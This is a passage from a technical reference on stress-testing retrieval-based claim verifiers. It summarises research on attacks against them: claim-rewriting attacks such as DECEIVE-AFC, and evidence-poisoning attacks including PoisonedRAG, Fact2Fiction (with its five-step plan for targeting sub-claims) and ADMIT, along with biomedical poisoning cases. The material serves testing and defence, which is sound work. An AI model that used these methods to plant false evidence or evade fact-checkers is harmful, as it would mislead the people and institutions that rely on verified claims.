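Decomposing a claim into sub-claims increases the number of searches. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) describes a medical setup in which each sub-claim is a separate query that retrieves ten passages. Suppose a verifier checks the claim that airborne droplets can travel six feet and remain in the air for three hours. A search for the whole claim might find a study that supports both parts, while a search for the distance alone might rank a conflicting study first. The verifier would then support the whole claim but refute the part about distance, even though each verdict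 is correct given the evidence retrieved for it.

### Passage order and conflicting papers

Two wordings can also retrieve the same passages in a different order. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested the effect of order using 920 yes-or-no health questions from the *HealthContradict* benchmark (2025). Each question comes with two web pages, one supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. Six open-weight models answered every question twice, once with each page first.

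| Model | Accuracy, correct page first | Accuracy, incorrect page first | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 16.5% |
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 11.4% |

All six models did better with the correct page first, although the difference for Qwen3.5-9B was small enough to be due to chance. That model still changed its answer to about 105 questions, but its accuracy barely moved because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

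Confidence scores don't reliably reveal the problem. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with the two pages in one order and "no" with the order reversed, both times with almost complete certainty. The pages are less opposed than their labels suggest, since one recommends exercise for improving blood fats and the other says exercise does not lower cholesterol directly.

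These figures probably overstate the effect on a scientific verifier with three verdicts. The models had to answer yes or no, so they could not report a conflict. Han and colleagues also turned off the written reasoning of two Qwen models and used evidence from ordinary web pages.

In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) had five models answer questions about medicines using PubMed abstracts. The models received either the five most relevant abstracts or the five that most contradicted the other search results. Javadi and colleagues report that the contradictory abstracts reduced the answers' word overlap with official medicine leaflets by 18.2% on average, but averaging the drops in their published scores gives only about 12%. Scores also fell by about 9% when the models received the abstracts that contradicted the others least, so most of the loss may come from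 using less relevant abstracts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that contradictions themselves make answers worse.

### Searches that change between runs

Even searches for the same claim can return different evidence on different days. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated its searches after about two months and found that the links overlapped by 45% in ordinary Google results and by 18% in Google's AI Overviews, which summarize search results. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the top three pages for two sets of questions overlapped by 47% and 40% after about three months. Factors other than time also matter, since *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources.

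Different sources do not necessarily make a system less accurate. *PASS-FC* (2025) reports that rerunning a fact-checking experiment after two months changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Individual verdicts could still have changed, as they did for Qwen3.5-9B. A tester who submits claim A in March and claim B in May cannot assume that the wording caused a contradiction. The tester should submit both claims close together and save the retrieved passages, as Saqlain did with every PubMed response.

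### An attack that alters only the claim

Ou and colleagues built DECEIVE-AFC to exploit both the search and the interpretation of its results. The attacker has black-box access and controls nothing except the claim. The attack draws on three families of alteration:

- **Misleading the search.** The attack uses rare synonyms, refers to people or organizations indirectly, adds irrelevant background, or spreads the important keywords across several clauses.
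- **Disrupting the reasoning.** It adds true but irrelevant statements, complicates the grammar, introduces conditional or speculative phrasing, or uses double negatives.
- **Adding steps.** It replaces a name with a description that the system has to resolve first, or restates a simple fact as several linked relationships.

Some of these, such as speculative phrasing, can change the correct verdict, which is why the attack includes a meaning check.

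GPT-4o writes an altered claim, and the program submits it to a surrogate for the target system, GPT-4o-search-preview, which is a language model with web search. GPT-4o then examines how the verdict and explanation changed. A planning component decides whether to stop, refine the claim, or switch to another alteration. Refining claims on a surrogate avoids sending the target hundreds of queries that its operator might notice.

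Ou and colleagues ran the attack on 1,642 claims (817 true and 825 false) from MOCHEG, a dataset of general news claims. They then submitted the results to three complete fact-checking systems. HiSS splits claims into sub-claims, LEMMA writes several search queries per claim, and DEFAME decides which search tools to use and how far to search.

| System | Accuracy on original claims | Accuracy under attack |
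|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-search-preview (surrogate) | 90.5% | 57.4% |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% |

Under attack, LEMMA and DEFAME did little better than a system that calls every claim false, which would score 50.2%. The attack success rates on the three target systems ranged from 18.8% to 31.4%. Simpler attacks that misspelled words or replaced letters with similar-looking characters reached at most 12.1%.

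Ou and colleagues attribute the failures to disrupted retrieval and reasoning, but they did not hold the evidence fixed, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from retrieval. They found that successful attacks changed the written explanations more than failed ones did, but this would happen whatever the cause, because an explanation for "false" differs from one for "true".

The results may not apply to scientific literature. Ou and colleagues note that the surrogate could often find a fact-checking article containing the original claim and its verdict. Rewording the claim may have kept the search from finding such articles, which are less likely to exist for a claim about a specific enzyme. Scientific verifiers have to find papers that may share few words with the claim, so their searches may already fail without an attack.

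The errors may also differ in kind from those in Ou and colleagues' test, which left out claims labelled "not enough information". That is the likely verdict when a scientific search finds nothing useful. In Saqlain's test, the two models gave it for 59% and 70% of claims when the claim itself was the search query, although it was correct for only 36% of the claims. Hiding the evidence may therefore work better for getting a true finding dismissed than for getting a false one endorsed.

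### The evidence-swap test

A tester can separate the effects of search and judgement by having the verifier judge each of two related claims on the evidence found for the other. This reference introduces the procedure below, which is not an established method.

1. Submit the equivalent claims A and B close together, and save the passages the verifier used for each, in order. Keep the pairs whose verdicts contradict each other.
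2. Turn off the search and the selection of passages. Obtain four verdicts: A on A's evidence, A on B's evidence, B on A's evidence, and B on B's evidence. Keep the text and order of each evidence set unchanged.
3. Repeat all four several times and take the most common verdict for each. If the original contradiction disappears, it may have been chance variation.
4. Compare the verdicts on A and B for each evidence set. Under the equivalence rule, they should match.

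The vitamin D studies in HealthVer provide an example. Let A be "vitamin D lowers the risk of COVID-19" and B be "vitamin D lowers the risk of coronavirus disease 2019". The second claim uses the full name of the same disease. Suppose that the search for A returns only the 51-country study, labelled as refuting the claim, and the search for B returns only the study of vitamin D deficiency, labelled as supporting it. A verifier that agrees with these labels would give these verdicts:

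| Claim | 51-country study (A's evidence) | Deficiency study (B's evidence) |
|---|---|---|
| A: COVID-19 | refuted | supported |
| B: coronavirus disease 2019 | refuted | supported |

The verdict changes when the study changes, but not when only the name does. The contradiction therefore came from retrieval, because each search returned only one side of a conflict in the evidence. The verifier did not violate the equivalence rule, so correcting how the model interprets claims would not fix the problem.

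The diagnosis would change if the two swapped verdicts were different. In the next table, A is still "refuted" and B is still "supported", each on its own evidence.

| A on B's evidence | B on A's evidence | What caused the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| supported | refuted | retrieval: the verdict follows the evidence |
| refuted | supported | reasoning: the verdict follows the wording |
| refuted | refuted | both: the wording matters only on B's evidence |
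| supported | supported | both: the wording matters only on A's evidence |

In the last two rows, the verifier violates the equivalence rule when it judges both claims on one evidence set, but not when it judges both on the other. If a swapped verdict is "not enough information", the tester can still check each evidence set separately. The same approach works for one-way entailment, using the rule for that relation instead of requiring equal verdicts. For a compound claim, the tester can have the verifier judge the whole claim and its parts on each evidence set in turn.

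The test identifies causes of contradiction, but it does not catch every error. Two wordings can receive the same wrong verdict. The effects of different wording and different evidence can also cancel out. For example, A and B may both be supported on their own evidence, although B is refuted on A's evidence. Swapping the evidence for a sample of pairs whose verdicts agree would reveal such violations.

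The repeats in step 3 are essential. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, answers to positively and negatively worded questions about the same trial abstracts reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. Two answers to the same positively worded question agreed only 76.2% of the time, so most of the disagreement did not require a change of wording. Even if each verdict independently had a 5% chance of differing from the model's usual one, a single run of all four would include at least one unusual verdict about 19% of the time.

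"Reasoning" in the table covers everything after the passages reach the model, including automatic rules applied to its answer. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 34 general claims that their verifier labelled "not enough information" although the correct label was decisive. The model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the model answered "not enough information" on 15 and gave a decisive verdict on 18, which the program's validation rules then overturned. The tester should therefore save the model's own verdict as well as the final one.

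Passage order needs a separate check. If A and B retrieved the same passages in different orders, a verdict that changes with the evidence shows sensitivity to order rather than missing papers. Testing both claims with the passages in the same order, then with that order reversed, would confirm this.

In the closest published comparison, *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards*, Llama-3.1-8B answered each paraphrase of a question using the documents retrieved for the original question. This raised answer consistency on the TriviaQA dataset from 77.8% to 88.5%. Across all six datasets, using the same documents removed between a quarter and a half of the inconsistency, and the rest came from how the model responded to the wording. These were general questions, so the proportions may differ for scientific claims. Testing with only the original question's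 documents also misses reasoning failures that occur with documents retrieved for a paraphrase.

The swap requires control over the evidence given to the verdict step, which black-box access does not provide. If a public service lists its sources, a tester can still compare the lists for A and B. If the lists differ, both causes remain possible. If they match in content and order, retrieval is a less likely cause, but the service may have used different passages from the same papers.

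## Testing with planted evidence

Rewording a claim can accidentally change a verifier's evidence set. An attacker can also change the set deliberately, without altering the claim, by poisoning the collection the verifier searches. The attack replaces v(c, E) with v(c, E′), where E′ contains at least one false passage.

To mislead a verifier, a false passage must rank above the search cut-off, and the model must then give it more weight than the genuine passages beside it. *RAGuard* (2026), which describes a defence against poisoning, also separates attacks on retrieval from attacks on the model that reads the results. The two steps overlap because an evidence set has limited room. If a verifier reads five passages and two are false, those two have displaced two genuine ones. The verdict may then change because the model relied on the false passages, or because it never received the two that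 were displaced.

If all five passages falsely state that the claim is true, "supported" is the correct label for that evidence, and the verifier has broken no consistency rule. Poisoning can therefore produce a false verdict without a reasoning error.

### What the attacker has to control

In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2023) classify attacks on evidence by their goal. Camouflaging hides genuine evidence, and planting introduces evidence for the verdict the attacker wants. They also distinguish an attacker who can replace existing text from one who can only add to it. They tested both kinds of attacker against KGAT, a trained classifier for FEVER's Wikipedia claims.

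| Attack | Access | Accuracy on supported claims | Accuracy on refuted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 89.0% | 71.2% |
| Camouflage with character changes that readers cannot see | replace | 39.7% | 50.3% |
| The same | add | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| Camouflage with paraphrases that omit the key detail | replace | 51.0% | 54.3% |
| The same | add | 88.8% | 71.0% |
| Planting evidence rewritten to agree with the claim | replace | not tested | 49.2% |
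| The same | add | not tested | 51.2% |

Camouflage fails when the original text remains, because the search still finds it. Planting works almost equally well whether the original text remains or is replaced. In scientific literature, replacing text would mean altering a published abstract, so planting is the more realistic threat.

How easily an outsider can add a passage depends on the collection. Anyone can post on the open web, but a search engine then has to index the page and rank it highly. Most poisoning experiments skip this step by putting the false passages directly into the collection. Preprint servers accept papers without peer review, so a false paper can enter any index that covers them. A curated collection such as SciFact's is much harder to add to, because the attacker would need a paper in a journal it covers or access to the database itself.

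Abdelnabi and Fritz found it much harder to change the verdict on a true claim to "refuted". They wrote counterclaims to 150 true claims by hand and generated evidence for the counterclaims. When they removed the genuine evidence, accuracy on the true claims was 42.0%. Adding the planted evidence, which was meant to refute the claims, raised accuracy to 52.6%. Some of the generated text supported the original claims by mistake, but the verdict often stayed at "supported" even when the planted text clearly contradicted the claim. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that the model looks for any agreement with the claim and ignores evidence against it.

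### Why splitting a claim weakened PoisonedRAG

PoisonedRAG is an earlier poisoning attack on systems that answer from retrieved passages. A language model writes passages that favour the attacker's verdict, and the attack puts the target claim at the start of each passage so that a search for the claim will find it. This method suits a verifier that uses the claim as its only query.

In *FACT2FICTION*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on a verifier of this kind and on two agentic ones: DEFAME, which Ou and colleagues also attacked, and InFact, which writes sub-questions and searches for each. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims that professional fact-checkers judged. Each claim has its own collection of web passages, 823 on average. At a poison rate of 8%, or about 66 false passages per claim, PoisonedRAG reversed 57.4% of the simple verifier's correct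 verdicts, 42.4% of DEFAME's and 45.3% of InFact's.

He et al. attribute the difference to decomposition, because a passage about the whole claim may not match or answer a narrower query. False passages made up 88.1% of what the simple verifier retrieved and 63.2% of what InFact retrieved, which fits this explanation. The share was 83.9% for DEFAME, so most of its protection came after retrieval.

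Decomposition did not protect against every attack. When the false passages did not begin with the claim, a 1% poison rate reversed 31.8% of InFact's verdicts and 25.7% of the simple verifier's.

### How Fact2Fiction targets the sub-claims

Fact2Fiction, the attack that He and colleagues designed, imitates decomposition. It assumes black-box access plus the ability to add passages. The attacker also needs the verifier's justification, the written explanation that accompanies its verdict. The attack has five steps:

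1. A language model splits the claim into as many as ten sub-questions.
2. It plans a false answer to each, so that the answers fit together and contradict the reasons in the justification.
3. It gives each sub-question a weight according to how much the justification relies on it, and divides the available passages in proportion.
4. It predicts the search queries that the verifier might use for each sub-question.
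5. A second language-model agent writes the passages and attaches a predicted query to each.

For example, DEFAME or InFact might refute the claim that a law bans gardening on the grounds that the law protects private gardens. The attack would then focus on that protection and devote little effort to how the public reacted to the law.

He and colleagues use three measures:

reversal rate = correct verdicts turned into their opposite ÷ all initially correct verdicts

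system fail rate = correct verdicts turned wrong in any way ÷ all initially correct verdicts

successful injection rate = false passages retrieved ÷ all passages retrieved

Their first measure, "attack success rate", counts only changes between "supported" and "refuted". Their system fail rate matches the attack success rate defined in the first section, because it also counts correct verdicts that become "not enough information".

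| Verifier | Attack | Reversal rate, 1% poisoned | System fail rate, 1% poisoned | Injection rate, 1% poisoned | Reversal rate, 8% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 47.6% | 65.6% | 42.4% |
| DEFAME | Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 55.8% | 64.8% | 63.6% |
| InFact | PoisonedRAG | 35.8% | 53.6% | 24.7% | 45.3% |
| InFact | Fact2Fiction | 46.0% | 65.3% | 25.4% | 59.9% |
| Simple | PoisonedRAG | 42.4% | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.4% |
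| Simple | Fact2Fiction | 43.4% | 68.3% | 68.1% | 65.7% |

With about eight passages per claim, Fact2Fiction did as much damage to DEFAME as PoisonedRAG did with 66. At the 1% rate, the two attacks had nearly equal injection rates on each verifier, so Fact2Fiction's advantage came from the content of its passages. On InFact, three-quarters of the retrieved passages were genuine, yet the attack reversed almost half of the verdicts.

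The system fail rates probably overstate the damage. He and colleagues ran the language models at a setting that varies their output, and included only claims that each verifier had judged correctly before the attack. Some of those verdicts would have changed on a second run even without planted passages, but the main comparison doesn't include such a run. The crudest attack, which planted the claim itself when the claim was false, gave DEFAME a fail rate of 35% to 38% regardless of how many copies it added. The differences between attacks are more reliable than the absolute rates.

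He and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time. The table gives the reversal rates.

| Version of Fact2Fiction | DEFAME, 1% | DEFAME, 8% | InFact, 1% | InFact, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 42.4% | 63.6% | 46.0% | 59.9% |
| Answers not aimed at the justification | 40.9% | 59.9% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| Passages divided equally among sub-questions | 34.6% | 59.6% | 33.6% | 56.9% |
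| Main claim attached instead of predicted queries | 39.4% | 49.4% | 43.4% | 47.8% |

The weighting matters most when passages are scarce. Eight passages split equally among up to ten sub-questions leave at most one for each, and without weighting the attack did no better than PoisonedRAG on InFact. The justification therefore helped the attacker mainly by showing which sub-questions decided the verdict. At the 8% rate there were enough passages for every sub-question, and matching the verifier's queries became more important. Publishing a justification lets users check a verdict but also gives an attacker this information. The attack was weaker but still effective against the defences He and colleagues tried.

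### False evidence that agrees with itself

Poisoning only part of a claim's evidence can leave a contradiction for the verifier to detect. He et al. give the example of a story that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The PoisonedRAG attack plants passages saying that the letter was real. If one of the verifier's sub-questions is where the story was first published, the verifier finds a satirical website, which undermines its answers to the other sub-questions.

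The same can happen with a scientific claim. The table shows the verdicts, with and without poisoning, for a false claim that joins a true part and a false part with "and".

| Planted evidence | Whole claim | True part | False part | Do the verdicts fit together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | refuted | supported | refuted | yes |
| For the whole claim only | supported | supported | refuted | no |
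| For the whole claim and the false part | supported | supported | supported | yes |

In the second row, the verifier supports a conjunction while refuting one of its parts. To confirm a violation, it would have to judge all three statements on the combined passages. In the third row, the verdicts are all consistent with each other, although two are false. A consistency check cannot detect an attack that makes all the related verdicts wrong in the same way.

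He and colleagues plan the false answers together. They argue that attacking each sub-question independently could produce contradictory answers, which would weaken the deception. Their experiments don't measure how much this coordination adds to the attack, because the version without targeted answers ignored the justification but still planned an answer to each sub-question.

How much an attacker must change also depends on the verdict they want. They must change the verdict on every false part to get a false conjunction supported, but on only one part to get a true conjunction refuted.

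Rewording the claim is no better at revealing coordinated evidence. Abdelnabi and Fritz planted passages for one wording of each refuted claim and then tested a paraphrase. Accuracy was 40.5% on the original wordings and 39.1% on the paraphrases. Both wordings retrieved the same false passages, so a verifier could satisfy the equivalence rule by giving both the same wrong verdict.

Planted passages can still conflict with each other on details the attacker did not plan. In one test by Abdelnabi and Fritz, three generated sentences named the same false distributor for a film but gave release dates in 2004, 2009 and 2012. Abdelnabi and Fritz propose extracting such details as new claims and checking those too. Planted passages also conflict with any genuine evidence left in the evidence set.

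### When genuine evidence stays in place

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether false passages can outweigh genuine ones in a verifier's verdict. Their attack needs no access to the verifier, only the ability to add up to five short passages per claim. It first collects web passages that contradict the verdict the attacker wants, as a stand-in for the evidence the verifier will find. A language model then writes a false passage, and a substitute verifier judges the claim using both the false passage and the web passages. If the verdict is not the one the attacker wants, the model revises the false passage.

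The tests used 100 claims from each of four datasets, including SciFact and HealthVer. The table gives reversal rates when the verifier read ten passages, one or five of which were planted.

| Dataset and model | PoisonedRAG, one | ADMIT, one | PoisonedRAG, five | ADMIT, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 54% | 63% | 85% |
| SciFact, GPT-4o | 28% | 48% | 75% | 82% |
| SciFact, o1-mini | 37% | 46% | 49% | 66% |
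| HealthVer, Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 43% | 64% | 76% |
| HealthVer, GPT-4o | 22% | 21% | 43% | 59% |
| HealthVer, o1-mini | 36% | 40% | 46% | 64% |

A single false passage reversed about half of the SciFact verdicts. ADMIT's advantage with one passage disappeared on HealthVer, where CorruptRAG did better against all three models. CorruptRAG is a simpler attack whose passages also dismiss opposing sources as outdated.

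The paper's headline result is an average attack success rate of 86% with fewer than one planted passage per million. That proportion comes from FEVER and Climate-FEVER, where the verifier searches 5.4 million passages. In SciFact, which has 5,183 abstracts, five planted passages are about one in a thousand. The 86% also seems to come from tests in which the attacker planted five passages and the verifier read only five. This left almost no genuine evidence, so the tests show little about whether false evidence can override it. When the verifier read ten passages, the average success rate was 80% for open-weight models, 67% for reasoning models and 65% for commercial ones.

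Even then, the genuine passages may have offered little opposition. Wu, Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge each of the ten passages separately and take a majority vote. On SciFact, this raised the reversal rate from 82% to 98%. If all five genuine passages had contradicted the planted ones, the vote would have tied. Most of the genuine passages therefore probably did not settle the claim, which is to be expected when few abstracts address it.

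The attack worked best on open questions. On FEVER, it succeeded for 52% of claims when the model's own knowledge, its verdict from retrieved evidence and the correct label all agreed. The rate was 75% when the model's knowledge and the retrieved evidence disagreed, and 98% when none of the three settled the claim. If scientific claims follow the same pattern, those about new drugs or rare diseases would be the easiest to attack.

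Attacks still succeeded when the model could search repeatedly. Against an agent that alternates between searching and reasoning, the attack success rate on SciFact rose from 65% with one planted passage per claim to 94% with five. On HealthVer, it rose from 37% to 88%. The agent tended to give a definite answer even when its evidence conflicted.

A tester can separate belief from displacement and chance by running the same claims under three conditions:

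1. Run the claims again on the clean collection. Any changed verdicts are due to chance.
2. Add true but irrelevant passages that rank high enough to push out genuine evidence. Further changes are due to displacement.
3. Keep all the genuine passages in the evidence set and add the false ones beside them. Changes beyond those in the first condition suggest that the model believed the false passages.

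### Poisoned biomedical literature

In earlier work, *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) attacked a different kind of system, the biomedical knowledge graph, which stores relations between drugs, diseases and genes as links. Software extracts the links from abstracts, and researchers use the graph to rank drugs that might treat a disease. The graph in the study came from 3,818,528 papers. Adding one false abstract moved 71.3% of the tested drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

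One abstract among millions can have this effect because few papers discuss any particular drug and disease together. When papers describe different relations between the two, the software takes a majority vote, so a false abstract determines the relation if no other paper links them. Yang and colleagues found that rare and new drugs were more vulnerable, and that a graph built from bioRxiv preprints was easier to poison than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers. Strict filtering of suspicious links reduced the effect but also removed many real links. The study measured rankings, so it does not show how often a claim verifier would return a false verdict.

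Later attacks target language models that retrieve evidence from such graphs. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports a 93.1% success rate on chosen questions after changing 48 of 94,496 words. That attack requires editing documents already in the collection, which is unrealistic for published papers. *KEPo* (2026) instead adds new text that presents the false fact as a later development of the true one. This is hard to guard against in science, where new findings often replace old ones.

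A Swedish experiment showed that false papers can reach public AI systems through a preprint server. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Osmanovic Thunström's team published two blog posts and two fake research reports in early 2024 about "bixonimania", a disease they had invented. The reports contained obvious jokes, but Futurism writes that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity treated the disease as real. ChatGPT's answers first described it as probably made up, then as real a few days later.

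These were general chatbots. No real research contradicted the fake papers, so their claims resembled the unsettled claims on which ADMIT did best. The experiment also shows why testers should plant evidence only in a private copy of a collection. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, a peer-reviewed article in the journal *Cureus* cited the fake preprints as real sources, and the journal later retracted the article.

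### Retracted papers

A retracted paper can mislead a verifier in the same way without any attacker. It is already in the collection, matches ordinary queries and reads like any other paper. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models classified the article as not retracted. When they identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason.

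The models rarely labeled valid articles as retracted. Thelwall found only 28 such errors in a test of 34,070 valid articles using titles and abstracts. But a model that always answered "not retracted" would make no such errors, so this is weak evidence that the models recognize valid work. None of them could look up an article's status online, as a verifier with web access could.

Removing retracted papers from the collection may not be enough, because a model can also have learned their claims during training. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) shows OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, confidently repeating an invalidated finding.

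Retractions also make it harder to decide which verdict is correct. SciFact's labels describe only the evidence, so "supported" can still be the correct label for a claim whose evidence comes from a retracted paper. A tester who wants verifiers to discount such papers has to state that rule and relabel the affected claims.

Retracted papers let a tester study bad evidence without writing any. The tester can choose claims supported only by a retracted paper and obtain three verdicts: one with the paper, one with the paper and its retraction notice, and one with neither. The last two verdicts should be "not enough information". A verifier that changes its verdict only when the paper is removed is not taking the notice into account. A verifier that returns "supported" without any evidence is probably relying on what it learned in training.

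## Checking that a changed verdict is a real error

Rewriting the claim or changing the evidence can change which verdict is correct. An attack program that checks only whether the verdict changed counts a justified change as a successful attack, so a verifier can appear weak for correctly changing its verdict when the meaning changed.

In an example from Cen and colleagues, the evidence describes *Danger UXB* as a British television series, and the original claim is that it is a desk. GPT-4.1, instructed to remove or weaken details, wrote that *Danger UXB* is a television series. The verifier correctly stopped refuting the claim, but this counts as an error in the ordinary attack success rate.

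A changed verdict reveals a contradiction only if the rewrite keeps the entailment that the consistency rule requires for that kind of alteration.

### What each check misses

| Check | Invalid rewrites it lets through | Valid rewrites it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | one changed word that reverses the claim | paraphrases in entirely new words |
| Fluency | any well-written change of meaning | clumsy but accurate wording |
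| Same technical terms | changes to ordinary words, such as "lower" to "greater" | true synonyms, such as "cerebrovascular accident" for "stroke" |
| Two-way entailment | mistakes by the entailment model, often where the wording is similar | deliberate one-way changes, such as "affects" for "suppresses" |
| One-way preservation | additions that change what the claim refers to | broader versions of a false claim that are still false |
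| Human review | errors outside the reviewer's field | correct terms the reviewer doesn't know |

Embedding similarity measures how closely the vectors of two texts align, with 1 for a perfect match. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check that uses this score to flag rewrites below 0.60 in a system where AI agents rewrite instructions. The check flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, all of which scored at least 0.832. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a score of 0.96.

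A higher threshold would have helped little, because 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, within the range of the unfaithful ones. A reversal can score higher than a thorough paraphrase because it often changes only one word, while the paraphrase changes most of them. The test was small and had a single annotator. Some stronger embedding models separated reversals from paraphrases when both shared the same proportion of words with the original.

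In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers of misinformation and related content, and found a similar gap between human judgments and BLEURT, a model trained to score how close two texts are in meaning. BLEURT gave the altered texts average scores of 0.68 to 0.86 out of 1, but human annotators judged that only 11% preserved the meaning. Part of the gap comes from long texts, because BLEURT averages its scores over sentences while people judge the whole text. Of the individual changes examined more closely, about half added false information, such as turning an athlete into a maid, and about a quarter negated the original.

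Two-way entailment is closer to what a tester needs to know, but it relies on a model that makes mistakes. Frias replaced the similarity score with an entailment model and measured how often it ranked a faithful rewrite above one that changed the meaning. It did so 83% of the time on one set of texts and 53% on a separately written set. Guessing would give 50%. The second set had only 40 rewrites, so its true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 71%.

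*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) describes some of the errors behind such results. Entailment models sometimes treated an expected event as one that had happened, or an accusation as a fact. They also gave high scores to meaningless sentences that shared words with the original text. A model with these weaknesses might accept "the drug lowered mortality" as a paraphrase of "researchers expected the drug to lower mortality".

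The results of human review depend on what people are asked. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argue that people may call two sentences similar just because few words differ. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. These attacks targeted classifiers of reviews, where a word swap is less likely to change a technical term than in a scientific claim.

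### T5-ParEvo's semantic checker

T5-ParEvo, the paraphrasing attack by Layne and colleagues, combines two of these checks. Four models trained on biomedical and scientific text list the technical terms in the original claim and the rewrite. The lists must match, including how often each term occurs, although a term may gain or lose "-s" or "-ed". An entailment model, which Layne and colleagues trained further on scientific text, then tests whether the claim and the rewrite entail each other.

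The biologist who reviewed T5-ParEvo's 155 successes on VeriSci rejected 82 of them, although all had passed this checker. The checker did worse on TextFooler's rewrites. The biologist accepted only 15 of those in all, so at least 73 of the 88 that the checker passed were unacceptable.

Layne and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the T5-ParEvo rejections to the science and one-third to grammar. Every percentage in their breakdown matches a whole number out of 36, so the breakdown probably covers only 36 of the 82 rejected claims.

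One claim stated that natriuretic peptides, a group of hormones, increase susceptibility to diabetes. A rejected rewrite changed "susceptibility to diabetes" to "diabetes risk factors", which makes it a different finding. Another claim compared monocytes (a type of white blood cell) that have high levels of a protein called Ly6C with those that have low levels. The rewrite dropped the word for "low", leaving the comparison unclear. Both rewrites kept the main technical terms but changed an ordinary word or a short qualifier.

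The checker also excludes true synonyms for technical terms, so a test that relies on it will miss one of the most likely causes of retrieval failure.

### AtomEval's preservation test

Cen and colleagues designed AtomEval to test rewrites of refuted claims. It divides a claim into atoms, which are small statements with a subject, a relation, an object and modifiers. The modifiers are details that can decide whether the statement is true, such as dates, quantities, places, comparisons and negations. In "the drug lowered blood pressure in women by 10%", the subject is "the drug", the relation is "lowered", the object is "blood pressure", and the modifiers are "in women" and "by 10%".

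The test has four steps:

1. A language model trained on 2,000 hand-labelled examples extracts the atoms from the original claim and the rewrite.
2. The program turns each of the original's atoms back into a short sentence.
3. An entailment model judges whether the rewrite entails that sentence, and fixed rules compare dates, quantities and words such as "only".
4. The rewrite passes if every atom of the original survives.

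Write H(C, C′) = 1 if the rewrite C′ preserves every atom of the claim C, and 0 if it does not. The validity-aware attack success rate (VASR) is then:

VASR = (1/N) × Σ wᵢ × H(Cᵢ, C′ᵢ)

N is the number of claims that the verifier correctly refuted before the attack. For each claim i, wᵢ is 1 if the verifier does not refute the rewritten claim, and 0 otherwise. Leaving out H gives the ordinary attack success rate. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) estimated a "real" success rate from human ratings instead.

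AtomEval needs to test entailment in only one direction because the original claims are refuted, and a rewrite that keeps the false statement is still false if it adds another detail. For supported claims, a tester would have to reverse the test and require the original to entail every atom of the rewrite, because otherwise a rewrite could add something false and still pass.

To check AtomEval's test, two annotators judged whether 400 rewrites were valid. Their initial agreement was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they then resolved their differences. AtomEval matched the final labels for 87.5% of the rewrites. Its published precision and recall imply that it accepted 210 rewrites, 40 of them invalid, and wrongly rejected 10 of the 180 valid ones. When it judged rewrites without splitting them into atoms, its accuracy fell to 69.5%.

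Agreement with annotators cannot reveal a problem in a definition that the annotators also use. One rewrite that AtomEval counts as valid describes Danger UXB as a type of desk with the same name as the television series. The rewrite keeps the statement that Danger UXB is a desk, but the name now refers to the desk instead of the series. Evidence about the series does not show whether such a desk exists, so "not enough information" would be a reasonable verdict, but the verifiers in the experiment had been trained only on supported and refuted claims.

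### What remains of the success rates

Cen and colleagues applied AtomEval to rewrites of 400 refuted claims from FEVER. GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B each rewrote every claim once with each of five strategies, without feedback from the verifier. The verifiers, Gemma-7B and BERT models trained on FEVER, judged each original claim and its rewrite on the same evidence.

The table shows some of the results. The similarity filter keeps successful attacks with an embedding score of at least 0.65. The fluency filter keeps those whose text is sufficiently predictable under a language model.

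| Strategy and rewriter | Verifier | Raw success rate | After similarity filter | After fluency filter | VASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | 78.40% | 32.00% | 48.00% | 0.27% |
| Omission, GPT-4.1 | Gemma-7B | 41.07% | 40.27% | 20.53% | 2.13% |
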